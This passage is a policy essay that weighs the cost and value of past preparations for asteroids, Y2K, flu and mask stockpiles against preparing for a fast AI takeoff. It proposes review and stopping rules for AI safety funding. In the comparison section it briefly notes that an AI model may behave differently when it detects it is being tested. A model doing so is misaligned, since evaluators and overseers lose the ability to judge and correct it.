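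The search cost about $4 million a year around 2010. At that rate, twelve years of searching would have cost $48 million, or about $53,000 for each expected death per year that it removed from the estimate.

The estimate fell because astronomers learned that the asteroids they had found would miss. The search could save lives only if it found an asteroid that was going to hit, early enough to deflect it or prepare for the impact. NASA first showed that it could change an asteroid's orbit in 2022, so the $53,000 figure makes the early search look somewhat better than it was.

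The size of the risk is also uncertain. *Ensemble Risk Assessment in Support of the 2016 NEO Science Definition Team* (Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues, 2017) estimates a total of 2,500 casualties a year, of which 180 would come from asteroids still undiscovered in 2023. The two models' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of two or more, but in both the asteroid search removes over 90 percent of it.

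Smaller asteroids cost far more to find. The NASA Near-Earth Object Science Definition Team's *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (2017) estimated that spending $750 million to $2 billion would cut the 180 casualties a year to below 80. That is up to $20 million for each yearly casualty removed, hundreds of times the rough figure for the first search. The search can still be worth the money because the benefit comes every year. The team valued the 180 casualties at about $757 million a year, so removing 100 of them would be worth about $420 million a year, enough to cover the cost within five years.

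Good calculations of the asteroid risk didn't lead to adequate funding. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for the search. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45 percent, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The budget did later grow, from $3.7 million in 2009 to about $150 million in 2019. Dreier (2019) points out in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that the arguments for the search hadn't changed, but NASA wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and a laboratory in Maryland needed a new mission.

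### Masks before 2020

Before 2020, governments mostly prepared too little for a pandemic. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the American government handed out about 85 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks) from its national stockpile, and it never replaced most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held only about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks that health officials thought a severe pandemic might require in a year. Nurses wore the same mask for days, and states bid against one another for new ones.

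Replacing the 85 million masks would have been cheap. At a dollar each, they would have cost $85 million, which is the value of eight or nine lives at $10 million per life. The table in Troy's *Heading off the next pandemic* lists flu pandemics beginning in 1889, 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or about one every 30 years. If masks last five years, the chance that a pandemic starts while they are still usable is roughly one in six. Buying them would therefore break even if they saved about 50 lives in a pandemic. Storage would add to the cost, but protecting hospital staff during COVID-19 would very probably have saved more than 50 lives.

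The mildness of the 2009 pandemic probably weakened support for pandemic preparations. Inside Story describes two Canadian doctors who blamed the fuss on the World Health Organization's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". They may have been right about 2009, but one mild pandemic is weak evidence of how bad the next will be, and masks work against many viruses.

Some stockpiles were poor value. Britain spent more than £400 million on the flu drug Tamiflu. Reviewers later found that it shortened symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. It was no use against COVID-19 either. The lesson of 2020 is therefore to stockpile cheap supplies that help in many different emergencies, rather than to stockpile more in general.

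### How far the cases resemble a fast takeoff

| | Had it happened before? | Did people know a remedy? | How much time was there to react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Yes, several flu pandemics | Yes, a vaccine | Weeks or months after a new outbreak |
| Year 2000 problem | No, though date errors were common | Yes, repair or replace the system | Years before a known date, and often time to fix faults afterwards |
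| Large asteroids | Yes, in the distant past | Partly, with no test of deflection until 2022 | Often decades, if astronomers look |
| Masks before 2020 | Yes, about every 30 years | Yes | Weeks |
| Fast AI takeoff | No | Only in part | Months or a few years, perhaps with little warning |

A fast takeoff is the only one of the five with no close precedent, no proven remedy and no known date. This makes its probability harder to estimate and spending less certain to help. Governments can buy masks that work, but there is not yet a method that reliably controls superintelligent AI.

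The year 2000 problem is the critics' best comparison, because experts warned of an unprecedented technological disaster and greatly overestimated it. Waiting for faults to appear before fixing them worked then because most were small and people could repair them. Much of the harm from AI may be like that, but a fast takeoff might leave no chance to correct a mistake.

AI risk is harder to survey than asteroid risk, the comparison advocates prefer. An asteroid doesn't respond to being watched, and a few more nights of observation usually settle where it is going. AI companies change their systems every few months, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. No survey of AI could remove 90 percent of the estimated risk as cleanly as NASA's asteroid survey did. The two risks do share one difficulty. According to the National Research Council, deflecting an asteroid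 can take decades, so governments may have to start before they are sure that it will hit.

The swine flu campaign is the most practical comparison. Preparing in stages is like making and storing the vaccine, while halting AI development is more like giving the injections. A halt affects everyone at once and may have unforeseen side effects, so it needs stronger evidence.

The even split among these four cases doesn't show how often preparation is worthwhile, because an advocate could have chosen four neglected warnings and a critic could have chosen four false alarms. Memory is biased too, because people remember disasters that nobody prepared for and forget most warnings of disasters that never happened. To learn how often preparation is worthwhile, someone would have to follow up every serious warning from, say, 1990, including the forgotten ones.

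### Signs that preparation has gone wrong

An estimate of danger that never falls is a bad sign. Early in 2025, astronomers put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 as high as 3.1 percent. By 24 February, more observations had cut it to 0.004 percent, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*. The higher figure was reasonable given the evidence at the time, and nobody had to defend it once better evidence came in.

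Estimates of AI risk may rise for good reasons, since AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. It is worrying, though, if an advocate can't name any result that would lower their estimate. For example, they might lower it if AI took over most AI research and progress hardly sped up. Critics should also be able to name a result that would raise their estimates.

A programme with no rule for stopping is another bad sign. The Senate's year 2000 committee closed on 29 February 2000, as its charter required. *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, in the Deseret News, credits the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, with disproving the saying that nothing is so permanent as a temporary government committee. There is no date after which the risk of a fast takeoff will have passed, so an AI programme needs a different rule. Its funding could end every three years unless reviewers from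 outside the field vote to renew it. Neustadt and Fineberg would also have officials publish every assumption behind a programme at the start, so that reviewers can check which ones have failed. Quiggin suggests giving someone the formal job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church long did before declaring anyone a saint.

Money is also likely to be misspent when nobody can say which risk it reduces. NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) recommended stating the goals of asteroid searches as the amount of statistical risk they eliminate. The number of AI safety researchers a funder has trained, like the number of telescopes in an asteroid search, doesn't measure how much risk has been eliminated. AI funders can't calculate risk the way astronomers do, and demanding exact figures would rule out useful early research.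 But funders can say which failure a project is meant to prevent, roughly how likely they think that failure is, and what result would persuade them to spend the money on something else.
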